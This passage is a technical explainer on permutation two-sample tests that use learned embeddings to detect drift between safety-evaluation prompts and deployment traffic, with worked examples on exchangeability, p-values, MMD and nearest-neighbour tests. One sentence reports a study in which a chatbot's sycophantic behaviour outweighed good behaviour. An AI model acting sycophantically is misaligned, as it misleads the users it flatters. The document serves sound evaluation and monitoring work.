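# Permutation two-sample tests with learned embeddings for detecting drift between safety-evaluation prompts and deployment traffic

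## Comparing evaluation prompts with deployment traffic

A permutation two-sample test checks whether two collections of data could have come from the same source. The analyst measures the difference between the collections, then pools the items and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, measuring the difference each time. If the original difference is larger than nearly all of those from the random splits, the analyst concludes that the sources differ. Developers of language models can use this test to check whether the prompts they used to evaluate a model's safety still resemble the prompts that users send. A prompt here means everything the model receives before it replies, including any earlier turns of the conversation.

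The check matters because of what a safety evaluation produces. An evaluator runs the model on a set of prompts, grades the responses and reports the harm rate, which is the share of prompts on which the model behaved in a way the evaluation counts as unsafe. Let P be the distribution of evaluation prompts, meaning the probability with which each possible prompt turns up when evaluators assemble their set. Let Q be the distribution of deployment prompts, the probability with which each one turns up in real use. If h(x) is the probability that the model responds unsafely to prompt x, the two harm rates are averages of h, weighted by how common each prompt is:

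$$R_P = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x), \qquad R_Q = \sum_x Q(x)\,h(x).$$

The model determines only h, and the weights depend on who supplies the prompts. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of questions about drug doses and on 0.1% of everything else. If dose questions make up 1% of the evaluation prompts, the measured harm rate is about 0.2%. If they make up 5% of the traffic, the same model's harm rate in deployment is about 0.6%, three times as high.

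The gap can be far wider when evaluators pick prompts because they are hard. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on prompts that OpenAI had taken from real traffic because they had previously led models to misbehave. In the violence category, 16.9% of responses to these prompts were unsafe, compared with 13.7 per 100,000 in ordinary use, a rate about 1,200 times lower. The hard prompts were also unreliable for predicting the direction of change. They correctly indicated whether a type of harm would become more or less common in 16 of 27 comparisons between a model and its predecessor. Running the new model on real conversations from the predecessor's users gave the right direction in 20.

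Hard prompts are useful in testing because they bring out failures too rare to appear in a modest sample of traffic. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra still bases one of its main comparisons on challenging production requests and adversarial testing by people. A harm rate from such a set describes how the model behaves on difficult prompts, and it can be read as a forecast for everyday use only if P and Q are alike.

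Much of the appeal of comparing prompts is that they need no grading. Measuring the harm rate again on current traffic would require graded responses. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists the shortage of trustworthy labels in live settings among the barriers to monitoring, since labels arrive late, are expensive or never arrive. Rare harms are also hard to measure because they require large samples. At a rate of 13.7 per 100,000, a sample of 1,000 responses contains 0.14 unsafe ones on average, so most such samples would contain none whether the rate had held steady or doubled.

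Suppose a developer drew 1,000 prompts at random from a product's traffic some months ago, ran a model on them and recorded the harm rate. These prompts are the evaluation sample. The developer now draws another 1,000 prompts from current traffic, the deployment sample, to find out whether the old harm rate still applies. Because both samples come from real use, they are easier to compare than a handwritten test set and deployment traffic would be.

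Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, worked at the same scale, comparing 1,000 prompts from each of two groups. They drew the prompts from WildChat, a public collection of about a million user queries to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They measured similarity with MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for more similar texts. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other on average. Prompts from earlier and later periods scored 0.54, and prompts from different places scored 0.05. The traffic of a single service can evidently change considerably within a year.

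### Input drift and behaviour change

Drift means that deployment inputs and evaluation inputs have different distributions (P ≠ Q). It can occur even if the model is exactly the one evaluators tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) mentions product changes, new tools, world events and the seasons as causes. Textbooks such as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) call it covariate shift when the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its outcome does not. For a harm rate, this means that the weights on the inputs change while h stays the same.

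A harm rate can also change because h changes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that providers update models under unchanged names and businesses fine-tune them for special tasks. Either kind of change can erode safe behaviour that earlier tests had found. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface in October 2025, starting from 14 opening prompts, and compared the results with an August run on the same prompts. Bad behaviours such as sycophancy outweighed good ones about tenfold in August, but by October the good ones led by a similar margin. A second language model played the user, so only the opening prompts were identical, but a reversal of that size is hard to attribute to the inputs.

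Measuring behaviour change means holding the prompts fixed and varying the model. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures the change between two successive versions of a system as the probability that they handle a request differently when it is drawn at random from a single distribution. For instance, the old version might answer a request that the new one declines or passes to a human. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a more elaborate method, a test that monitors a model's outputs after its initial evaluation and lets the user set how much change to tolerate. It detected changes in toxicity and translation quality with hundreds of prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a two-sample test of P = Q, where P and Q are distributions of a model's outputs, such as a commercial service's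 replies last year and today. The same mathematics applies to prompts, but the result then supports a conclusion about the prompts rather than the model's behaviour.

Williams and colleagues write r<sub>c</sub>(X → Y) for the rate of misbehaviour c when model X answers prompts from the deployment of model Y. Running GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the same prompts isolates behaviour change. Running GPT-5.4 on prompts from GPT-5.2's users, and then on prompts from its own users, isolates drift in the prompts. They made this second comparison and found that switching prompts changed the rate by a factor of about 2.5 at most in any category.

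A two-sample test on prompts can detect only drift in the prompts. If a provider replaces the model and users keep sending the same mix of requests, the prompt distributions will still match, but the harm rate measured on the old model may be badly wrong for the new one.

### The parts of a two-sample test

Raw text is hard to compare because almost no two prompts are worded identically. Analysts therefore pass each prompt through an encoder, usually a neural network, which turns it into a fixed-length list of numbers called its embedding. A trained encoder tends to give similar numbers to texts with similar content. The developer's encoder produces 768 numbers per prompt. The pooled sample combines the two samples without their "evaluation" and "deployment" labels. Once encoded, it is a table of 2,000 rows and 768 columns, and the rest of the test uses this table instead of the text.

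The hypothesis under test, called the null hypothesis, is P = Q. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) lays out the procedure in four steps:

- Choose a significance level α, commonly 0.05.
- Compute a test statistic, a single number that tends to be larger the more the samples differ. The distance between the average embedding of the evaluation sample and that of the deployment sample would do.
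- Find the p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if P = Q.
- Reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below α.

To run a permutation test, the developer repeatedly splits the 2,000 rows at random into two groups of 1,000. The p-value is calculated from how often the distance between the group averages matches or exceeds the observed distance.

Such a test can go wrong in two ways. It can reject when P = Q, and the probability of this is the false alarm rate, or type I error. It can also fail to reject when P ≠ Q, a miss, or type II error. Power is the probability of avoiding a miss. In the notation of *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025), slightly simplified, a test Δ takes the value 1 when it rejects and 0 otherwise, and

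$$\Pr_{P=Q}(\Delta = 1) \le \alpha, \qquad \Pr_{P \neq Q}(\Delta = 0) \le \beta,$$

which gives power of at least 1 − β.

The analyst sets the acceptable false-alarm rate, α. A developer who ran the test every week at α = 0.05 could expect two or three false alarms in a year without drift. Power is harder to specify because Q can differ from P in endlessly many ways, and the test's power depends on the difference. *Compress Then Test* (2023) therefore defines the miss rate for a specific P and Q. The same test might nearly always detect drift when half of a week's traffic turns to programming, but hardly ever when one prompt in 500 uses a new jailbreak (a wording that gets around a model's safeguards).

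Researchers applied this scheme to other machine-learning inputs well before they applied it to chatbot prompts. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) shifted image datasets in controlled ways, such as adding noise or removing part of a class. They reduced each image to a shorter representation, in several cases 32 numbers, and tested at α = 0.05 whether the original and shifted images had the same distribution. Encoding prompts and then running a two-sample test follows the same two steps.

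### From a non-rejection to a safety claim

Suppose the developer runs the test and gets a p-value of 0.40. The test does not reject P = Q, and the developer concludes that the harm rate from the earlier evaluation still holds. Drawing that conclusion from the p-value requires six premises.

1. The pooled prompts are exchangeable if P = Q. Items are exchangeable when their joint distribution stays the same however one reorders them. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces the exact significance level of a permutation test to this property. The premise concerns more than the distribution of each prompt taken singly. It also covers the ties between prompts, such as those that arise when one user sends forty near-identical requests in an afternoon.

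2. The embedding keeps them exchangeable. The developer shuffles rows of numbers, so the rows need the same symmetry as the prompts behind them. This brings in the history of the encoder. Its makers may have finished it before anyone drew either sample, or someone may have trained it on the evaluation prompts, on this week's prompts, or on both.

3. Distance in the embedding reflects the differences that matter. A difference matters here if it bears on how likely the model is to respond unsafely. Encoders can give different prompts the same or nearly the same numbers. Rabanser and colleagues note that for any such compression one can construct a case in which the inputs shift and the distribution of the representations does not, though they guess that this seldom happens unless an adversary arranges it. The premise is that whatever the encoder drops is irrelevant to safety.

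4. The samples are large enough to reveal such differences. This is a claim about power, and it has content only for a shift of some stated kind and size. If a new type of harmful request makes up 0.5% of this week's traffic, the deployment sample holds about five examples of it. The premise, applied to that shift, is that five rows out of 2,000 would usually push the statistic beyond the range of the shuffles.

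5. A non-rejection supports closeness. A p-value of 0.40 means that about 40% of the shuffles gave a distance at least as large as the real one. The data, in other words, offer little evidence of a difference. The premise turns this into evidence that any difference is small. Kaplan raises the matching issue for studies of model behaviour: when one of them finds no change, how big a change might it have overlooked?

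6. Close inputs imply similar harm rates. Premises 1 to 5 lead at most to the claim that P and Q are close in the respects that the embedding captures. The last premise carries that closeness over to R<sub>P</sub> and R<sub>Q</sub>. It takes for granted that h has not changed since the evaluation, so that the developer still runs the same model with the same settings. It also takes for granted that harm does not cluster in whatever small part of the traffic still differs. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish benign shifts, which hardly affect a model's performance, from malignant ones, which damage it, and a shift of either sort can be small.

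## Exchangeability and the permutation p-value

The developer's argument starts from the premise that the 2,000 pooled prompts are exchangeable if P = Q. Write the pool as a list Z<sub>1</sub>, …, Z<sub>N</sub> with N = 2,000, evaluation prompts first. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define the list as exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of the positions 1 to N,

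$$(Z_1,\dots,Z_N) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(N)}),$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same joint distribution as". Put another way, given which 2,000 prompts the pool contains, every order of them is equally likely.

Exchangeable items have the same marginal distribution, but they can depend on one another. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two yes/no items that take the values (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each and (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each. Swapping the items leaves their joint distribution unchanged, yet a 1 in first place lowers the chance of a 1 in second place from 1/2 to 1/4. Drawing prompts without replacement from a fixed log creates a milder negative dependence, since the same prompt cannot be drawn twice.

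Items that are independent and identically distributed are exchangeable, so if the developer draws all the prompts independently, P = Q makes the whole pool exchangeable. Neither independence nor identical distribution is enough alone. A prompt from P and a prompt from Q can be independent, but if P ≠ Q, swapping them changes the joint distribution. For identical distribution without independence, suppose the first two prompts in a list are copies of a single random draw from P, and the third is a separate draw from P. Each prompt follows P, but the first always matches the second and usually differs from the third, so swapping the second and third changes the joint distribution.

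### A test small enough to do by hand

Suppose the encoder gave each prompt one score instead of 768 numbers, and each sample held three prompts. The evaluation scores are 1, 2 and 4, and the deployment scores are 5, 7 and 9. The developer suspects that scores have risen, so she uses the deployment mean minus the evaluation mean as the statistic, which is 4.67.

There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six scores carry the label "deployment". (Six scores have 720 orders, but reordering scores within a group leaves the groups unchanged, so 36 orders correspond to each labelling.) If the pool is exchangeable, all 20 labellings were equally likely. These five give the largest differences:

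| Labelled "deployment" | Labelled "evaluation" | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 9 (observed) | 1, 2, 4 | 4.67 |
| 4, 7, 9 | 1, 2, 5 | 4.00 |
| 2, 7, 9 | 1, 4, 5 | 2.67 |
| 4, 5, 9 | 1, 2, 7 | 2.67 |
| 1, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 5 | 2.00 |

Only the observed labelling reaches 4.67, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Labellings that tie with the observed one are also counted, which raises the p-value. If the deployment scores had been 2, 7 and 9, four labellings would have reached the observed difference of 2.67, and the p-value would have been 4/20, or 0.20.

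This test is one-sided. If the developer had tested only whether the means differ, the labelling that puts 1, 2 and 4 in deployment would have tied with the observed one. The p-value would then be 2/20, and a two-sided test with three observations per sample could never reject at α = 0.05. A distance between two groups of embeddings has no sign, so the same doubling applies when the groups are equal in size.

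The reasoning goes back to a tea tasting that R. A. Fisher described in 1935. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) retells the story. A colleague claimed to be able to tell whether the milk or the tea was poured first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups had the milk poured first, so a taster who was guessing would get every cup right with probability 1/70.

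Two samples of 1,000 have about 2 × 10<sup>600</sup> labellings. The developer can only try a random selection of them. Having fixed the statistic T, including the encoder it relies on, the developer computes T with the real labels and again after each of B random shuffles of the labels. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one}}{B+1}$$

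The test rejects if p ≤ α.

### Why the false alarm rate stays within α

If the pool is exchangeable and T is a fixed function, then Pr(p ≤ α) ≤ α for every α, any sample sizes and any number of shuffles. The proof below follows an argument in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022). Let T<sub>0</sub> be the statistic with the real labels and T<sub>1</sub>, …, T<sub>B</sub> its values after the shuffles.

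The first step is to show that these B + 1 values are themselves exchangeable. Because the pool is exchangeable, randomly shuffling it before the developer receives it would change none of the probabilities. T<sub>0</sub> would then come from a random ordering of the original list, and the other values would come from shuffling that ordering again. Each new shuffle produces another random ordering, independent of the earlier one. All B + 1 values therefore come from independent random orderings of the same 2,000 items, so they are exchangeable.

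Next, read the p-value as a rank. Its numerator counts how many of the B + 1 values are at least as large as T<sub>0</sub>, with T<sub>0</sub> itself included. Let k be α(B + 1), rounded down to a whole number. Then p ≤ α exactly when that count is k or less. In any list of numbers, at most k entries can have so few entries at or above them, and ties can only reduce the number that qualify. Since T<sub>0</sub> is equally likely to be any entry in the list, the chance that it qualifies is at most

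$$\frac{k}{B+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 999 shuffles and α = 0.05, the test rejects the hypothesis of no drift if the observed statistic T<sub>0</sub> is among the 50 largest of the 1,000 values. Without drift, this happens at most one time in 20.

The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions or the length of the embeddings, and it does not need large samples. It requires only that T be the same function for every ordering. A constant T meets this condition and never raises a false alarm, because it always gives p = 1, but it also never detects drift. Fitting the embedding to the original evaluation sample and keeping it fixed during the shuffles violates the condition.

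If there are no ties and α(B + 1) is a whole number, the false alarm rate is exactly α. Ties usually lower it, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) points out for discrete data.

### The added 1 and the number of shuffles

The 1 in the numerator stands for the real labelling, which the proof treats as one of B + 1 draws. Leaving it out gives b/B, where b is the number of shuffles that match or beat the real value. This looks like the natural choice, and it is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that all 2 × 10<sup>600</sup> labellings would give. But Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that, without ties, rejecting when b/B ≤ α produces false alarms at the rate

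$$\frac{\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1}{B+1},$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With 1,000 shuffles and α = 0.05 the rate is 5.1%, which hardly matters. At α = 0.0001 it is about 0.001, ten times too high, because b/B is exactly zero in one run out of 1,001 even when nothing has changed.

Such errors add up when an analyst runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene differed between the groups, and those results would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. A developer who tested hundreds of topics or languages separately could have the same problem.

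With the 1 included, p cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), which is 0.001 for 999 shuffles and 0.05 for 19. If the developer tested each of the 768 embedding coordinates separately and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests, each coordinate would need a p-value of at most 0.05/768. With fewer than 15,359 shuffles, no coordinate could reach that threshold, however large the drift.

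The formula slightly overstates the p-value because a random shuffle can reproduce the real labelling. Phipson and Smyth calculate that the error is about 2% for a p-value of 0.05 when the statistic has 1,000 possible values. With 2 × 10<sup>600</sup> labellings, the error is negligible.

More shuffles do not always make the test more powerful. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power*, trace this to rounding. At α = 0.05, a test with either 19 or 38 shuffles rejects only if no shuffle reaches the real value. If each shuffle has a 3% chance of reaching it, the test rejects 56% of the time with 19 shuffles but only 31% of the time with 38. They recommend choosing the number of shuffles B so that (B + 1)α is a whole number, for example 999 instead of 1,000. The choice between those two makes little difference, since by their bound the extra shuffle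 lowers power by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Because the shuffles are random, two runs on the same data can disagree. If 4% of all labellings give a test statistic at least as extreme as the real one, a test with 999 shuffles will reject at α = 0.05 in about 94% of runs. The false-positive guarantee covers a single run, so it no longer holds if a developer reshuffles until the p-value drops below 0.05.

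### Which shuffles the test may use

The proof relied on the fact that shuffling a shuffled list gives another random ordering of the same kind. This holds when every permutation is equally likely, but it can fail when the analyst allows only some of them. Ramdas and colleagues give an example with four numbers drawn independently from one normal distribution, where the statistic is the sum of the first two. The analyst allows three arrangements: the original, one that swaps the first number with the third and the second with the fourth, and one that swaps the first with the fourth and the second with the third. Both swaps move the last two numbers to the front, so they give the same sum. That sum is smaller than the original half the time, which makes the p-value 1/3, so a test at α = 1/3 has a false alarm rate of 1/2.

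The test fails because doing one swap after the other produces an arrangement outside the permitted set. A set of permutations is called a subgroup if combining or undoing its members always gives another member. Adding the missing arrangement, which exchanges the first number with the second and the third with the fourth, makes the set a subgroup. The p-value is then 1/2 or 1, with equal probability, and the test is valid again.

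Hemerik and Goeman stress this condition because it is easy to overlook. They argue that Phipson and Smyth's proof is incomplete because it treats shuffles of the observed data as fresh samples from the null distribution. Some researchers have also overlooked the condition in practice by using only "balanced" permutations, which for the developer would mean putting exactly 500 evaluation prompts and 500 deployment prompts in each shuffled group. These permutations do not form a subgroup, and using them raises too many false alarms, even though they seem to mix the samples especially thoroughly.

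Ramdas and colleagues credit Hemerik and Goeman with a correction that works for any set of permutations, and extend it to permutations drawn with unequal probabilities. The analyst draws one permutation at random from the set and undoes it before applying each permutation in the set. In the four-number example, the p-value becomes 1/3 with probability 1/6, 2/3 with probability 1/3, and 1 with probability 1/2, which meets the guarantee.

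Using a well-chosen subgroup of permutations can greatly reduce computation. Many statistics add up similarities between pairs of prompts, and 2,000 prompts form four million ordered pairs, which the computer must add up again after each shuffle. In *Cheap Permutation Testing*, Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey (2025) group the data into equal bins and shuffle the bins instead of the individual items. With 100 bins of 20 prompts, each shuffle needs only 10,000 precomputed totals. They prove that the test keeps its exact control of false alarms and has nearly the power of the full version.

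### What a rejection counts against

The test's null hypothesis is that the whole pool is exchangeable, and the theorem does not involve P or Q. A rejection is evidence against exchangeability, but further argument is needed to treat it as evidence of a particular kind of drift.

Suppose the score measures how risky a prompt looks, and the developer only wants to know whether average risk has changed. Two samples with equal means and unequal spreads are not exchangeable, because an extreme score is more likely to belong to the sample with the wider spread. The theorem therefore does not limit how often the test rejects when the means are equal. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, worked out what happens in large samples. Let the evaluation sample have m prompts and variance σ<sub>P</sub>², and the deployment sample n prompts and variance σ<sub>Q</sub>².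 When the two means are equal, the variance of the difference in sample means, and the variance that the shuffles produce, are approximately

$$\text{actual: } \frac{\sigma_P^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{n}, \qquad \text{shuffled: } \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{m}.$$

Shuffling in effect swaps the two sample sizes in the formula for the variance of the difference in means. The formulas agree if m = n or if the variances are equal, so with 1,000 prompts on each side the developer's comparison of means is approximately valid. With 200 evaluation prompts whose scores have a standard deviation of 3, and 2,000 deployment prompts with a standard deviation of 1, the actual variance is nearly five times the variance under shuffling. A two-sided test at α = 0.05 would then reject about 37% of the time even when the means are equal. If the standard deviations were swapped, the test would almost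 never reject when the means are equal, and it could miss a real change in the mean.

The remedy is to studentise the statistic, which means dividing it by an estimate of its own standard error:

$$S = \frac{\bar{Y} - \bar{X}}{\sqrt{s_X^2/m + s_Y^2/n}}.$$

Here X̄ and s<sub>X</sub>² are the mean and variance of the evaluation scores, Ȳ and s<sub>Y</sub>² are those of the deployment scores, and the developer recalculates all four after every shuffle. When the population means are equal, the distributions of the actual and shuffled values of S both approach the standard normal as the samples grow. Chung and Romano prove that the test is then approximately valid for equal means and still exact when P = Q. Ritzwoller and colleagues tried both versions on US earnings data, after recentring men's and women's log earnings to have equal means. In samples of 100 people, the plain difference in means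 rejected too often, while the studentised version rejected at about the intended rate.

The problem is worse for medians, because equal sample sizes do not fix it. Chung and Romano simulated samples from a bell-shaped logistic distribution and a uniform one from −10 to 10, both with median zero. A nominal 5% test rejected between 9.9% and 22.6% of the time, and the rate rose with the sample size. Studentising the test statistic brought the rate back towards 5%.

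For a developer who wants to detect any drift, a rejection caused by a change in spread is correct, but it would be a mistake to report it as a change in average risk. Ritzwoller and colleagues warn that the developer could even get the direction wrong, reporting a rise when the true mean has fallen slightly. The developer can also miss the change altogether, because with equal sample sizes a test based on the difference in means detects a pure change in spread at only about its false-alarm rate.

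Dependence can cause rejections even when P = Q. If a news event affects all 2,000 prompts alike, the pool can still be exchangeable, but dependence that ties a prompt to its position in the list is harmful. A permutation test can detect this kind of dependence within a single sequence, as Ritzwoller and colleagues show with an old dispute about whether basketball players have a "hot hand". Cornell University players took 100 shots each, and the statistic compared their success rate after three hits in a row with their rate after three misses in a row. Shuffling a player's shots changes their order but not the number of hits, so one player's low p-value of 0.0008 came from the order of the shots alone. Another player's p-value was 0.375.

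The same thing can happen with two samples. Suppose that in the test with six scores, the three evaluation scores are copies of one random draw and the three deployment scores are copies of another draw from the same distribution. Every score has the same distribution, so there is no drift. But the deployment draw is larger half the time, and then the real labelling is the most extreme of the 20 and the one-sided p-value is 0.05. The test therefore raises a false alarm half the time, when it should do so at most 5% of the time. Bursts of similar prompts from one user create some of the same dependence in real traffic.

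## What a distance between embeddings measures

A permutation test keeps its false alarm rate with any fixed statistic, so the developer can choose the statistic for its power. This means choosing an encoder and a distance between the two sets of embeddings it produces. Suppose for now that the encoder was finished before either sample was drawn. Let X be the embedding of a random evaluation prompt and Y the embedding of a random deployment prompt.

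The distance between the two average embeddings is unaffected by any change that leaves the averages the same. For example, an encoder might give one number per prompt, with evaluation prompts split equally between −1 and +1 and deployment prompts split equally between −3 and +3. Both averages are zero, although no deployment prompt has the same embedding as any evaluation prompt.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

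Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, get round this by comparing the averages of many functions of the embedding. The function x², for instance, averages 1 on the evaluation prompts above and 9 on the deployment prompts. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest gap that any function in a chosen family F produces:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \sup_{f \in F}\big(\mathbb{E}\,f(X) - \mathbb{E}\,f(Y)\big).$$

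The family needs a limit, because with unlimited choice some function would separate any two finite samples that share no points. A kernel supplies the limit. It is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two embeddings are, and F consists of the functions one can build from weighted sums of such scores, with a cap on their overall size. The maximum then has a simple form. If X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws from the same distributions as X and Y,

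$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y).$$

This is the average similarity within the evaluation distribution, plus that within the deployment distribution, minus twice the average similarity between them. With m evaluation embeddings x<sub>i</sub> and n deployment embeddings y<sub>j</sub>, an unbiased estimate is

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne i'} k(x_i,x_{i'}) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j \ne j'} k(y_j,y_{j'}) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j).$$

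The first two sums leave out each embedding's similarity to itself, so the estimate can fall slightly below zero when the samples are alike, even though the true squared MMD is never negative.

The choice of kernel determines which differences count. The linear kernel k(x, y) = xy gives the squared distance between the averages, which is zero in the example. The Gaussian kernel is

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

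where the bandwidth σ sets how far apart two embeddings can be and still count as similar. With σ = 1, two random evaluation embeddings coincide half the time and lie 2 apart otherwise, so their average similarity is (1 + e<sup>−2</sup>)/2, or 0.568. For deployment the figure is 0.500, because −3 and +3 are too far apart to add anything noticeable. An evaluation and a deployment embedding are 2 or 4 apart, with average similarity 0.068. The squared MMD is 0.568 + 0.500 − 2 × 0.068, or about 0.93.

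A kernel can also detect one change and miss another. The polynomial kernel (1 + xy)² compares only means and variances, so it detects the move from ±1 to ±3. But if deployment prompts instead land on −2, 0 and +2 with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8, the mean is still 0 and the variance is still 1, so the kernel gives a distance of exactly zero.

| Statistic | ±1 against ±3 | ±1 against −2, 0, +2 |
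|---|---|---|
| Squared MMD, linear kernel | 0 | 0 |
| Squared MMD, polynomial kernel | 64 | 0 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Energy distance | 2 | 0.63 |

(The rows use different scales, so only the comparison with zero is meaningful. The energy distance comes up below.)

A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The Gaussian kernel has this property for embeddings of any dimension. In *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009) show that a bounded, continuous kernel that depends only on the difference x − y is characteristic exactly when its Fourier transform is not zero throughout any range of wavelengths. The Fourier transform describes how strongly the kernel weights variation at each wavelength.

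A non-zero weight can still be tiny. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the kernel, clearly different distributions can have an MMD arbitrarily close to zero if they differ only in fine detail. Suppose evaluation scores follow a standard normal curve, and deployment scores follow the same curve multiplied by 1 + sin(2πx). The fractional part of the score, measured up from the nearest whole number below, is less than one half for 50% of evaluation prompts and 82% of deployment prompts. Yet the squared MMD with σ = 1 is only about 6 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, less than a thousandth of the chance variation in its estimate with 1,000 prompts per sample.

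A smaller bandwidth would pick up those ripples, but if it is too small, only near-duplicates count as similar. A very large bandwidth makes the Gaussian kernel behave almost like the linear one, so the test responds mainly to a change in the average embedding. A common compromise is to set σ to the median distance between pairs of embeddings in the pooled sample, which doesn't change when the labels are shuffled.

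The function that attains the maximum, which Gretton and colleagues call the witness function, also helps explain a rejection. Its value at a point t is proportional to the average similarity of t to the evaluation embeddings minus the average similarity of t to the deployment embeddings. The developer can compute this value for all 2,000 prompts and read those with the most extreme values.

### Energy distance, classifiers and nearest neighbours

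The energy distance uses distances directly and needs no bandwidth:

$$D = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert.$$

In the ±1 and ±3 example, the energy distance equals 6 − 1 − 3 = 2. It is positive whenever the distributions of X and Y differ, as long as their average lengths are finite. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, prove that it is an MMD in another form, with a kernel built from distances. They also show that raising the distances to a different exponent can give a more powerful test. The exponent has to stay below 2, because squared distances turn the formula into twice the squared gap between the averages, which is zero for ±1 against ±3.

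A classifier two-sample test uses a trained classifier to detect a difference between two samples. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure: the analyst labels each row by sample, trains a classifier on some of the rows to predict the label, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If P = Q, the classifier's predictions are no better than guesses. With 1,000 held-out rows, the developer would reject P = Q at α = 0.05 if the classifier labeled at least 527 correctly.

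This test detects whatever differences the classifier can learn. In the ±1 and ±3 example, a logistic regression on the raw number would find no difference, since by symmetry the best slope is zero, but a classifier that used the number's absolute value would make no mistakes. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared papers from different subject categories of a machine-learning conference, their small neural network distinguished all five pairs of categories in every run. An MMD test distinguished each pair in 88% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair.

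The classifier's accuracy is easy to interpret, and the prompts it labels most confidently show where the samples differ. But accuracy stays close to chance when the drift affects few prompts. If 2% of deployment prompts are of a kind absent from the evaluation and the rest match, the best possible classifier is right only 51% of the time. A more flexible classifier can find subtler patterns, but it needs more prompts for training, which leaves fewer for the test.

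Nearest-neighbour tests count the prompts whose nearest neighbour in the pooled data comes from their own sample. Norbert Henze's 1988 version counts these matches in both samples. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) counts them only in a reference sample, which here would be the developer's evaluation prompts. With 1,000 prompts in each sample, shuffling the sample labels gives an average of 1,000 × 999/1,999, or about 500, matches in the reference sample.

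Zakharov and colleagues compared several tests on synthetic data with 250 points per sample and between 2 and 2,500 dimensions. When the mean shifted, the most powerful tests were MMD and Hotelling's T², a classical test for a difference in means. When the second sample was more spread out, ASK-NN did best, MMD came second, and Henze's test lost nearly all its power.

Geometry explains the failure. Suppose all 768 coordinates are independent, with standard deviation 1 in the evaluation sample and 2 in the deployment sample. The average squared distance is 1,536 between two evaluation prompts, 3,840 between an evaluation and a deployment prompt, and 6,144 between two deployment prompts. Distances vary little around these averages, so practically every prompt's nearest neighbour is an evaluation prompt. Henze's count is 1,000 matches from the evaluation sample and none from deployment, almost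 the same total as shuffling would give on average, 999.5. The one-sided count is 1,000, compared with 500 under shuffling.

If deployment prompts were instead the less varied group, as when traffic narrows to a few uses, the one-sided count would fall towards zero. ASK-NN rejects only for large counts, so it would miss this change. Zakharov and colleagues prove that their test detects any difference given large enough samples, but the proof assumes a fixed number of dimensions, and their synthetic experiments only made the second sample wider. A developer worried about narrowing traffic could also reject for unusually low counts.

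Text embeddings also made ASK-NN's false alarm rate stray from 5% when Zakharov and colleagues ran it on paper abstracts by people and by GPT-4 and took the p-value from a normal approximation. Computing the p-value by shuffling the labels instead brought the rate back close to 5%.

### Information lost in the encoding

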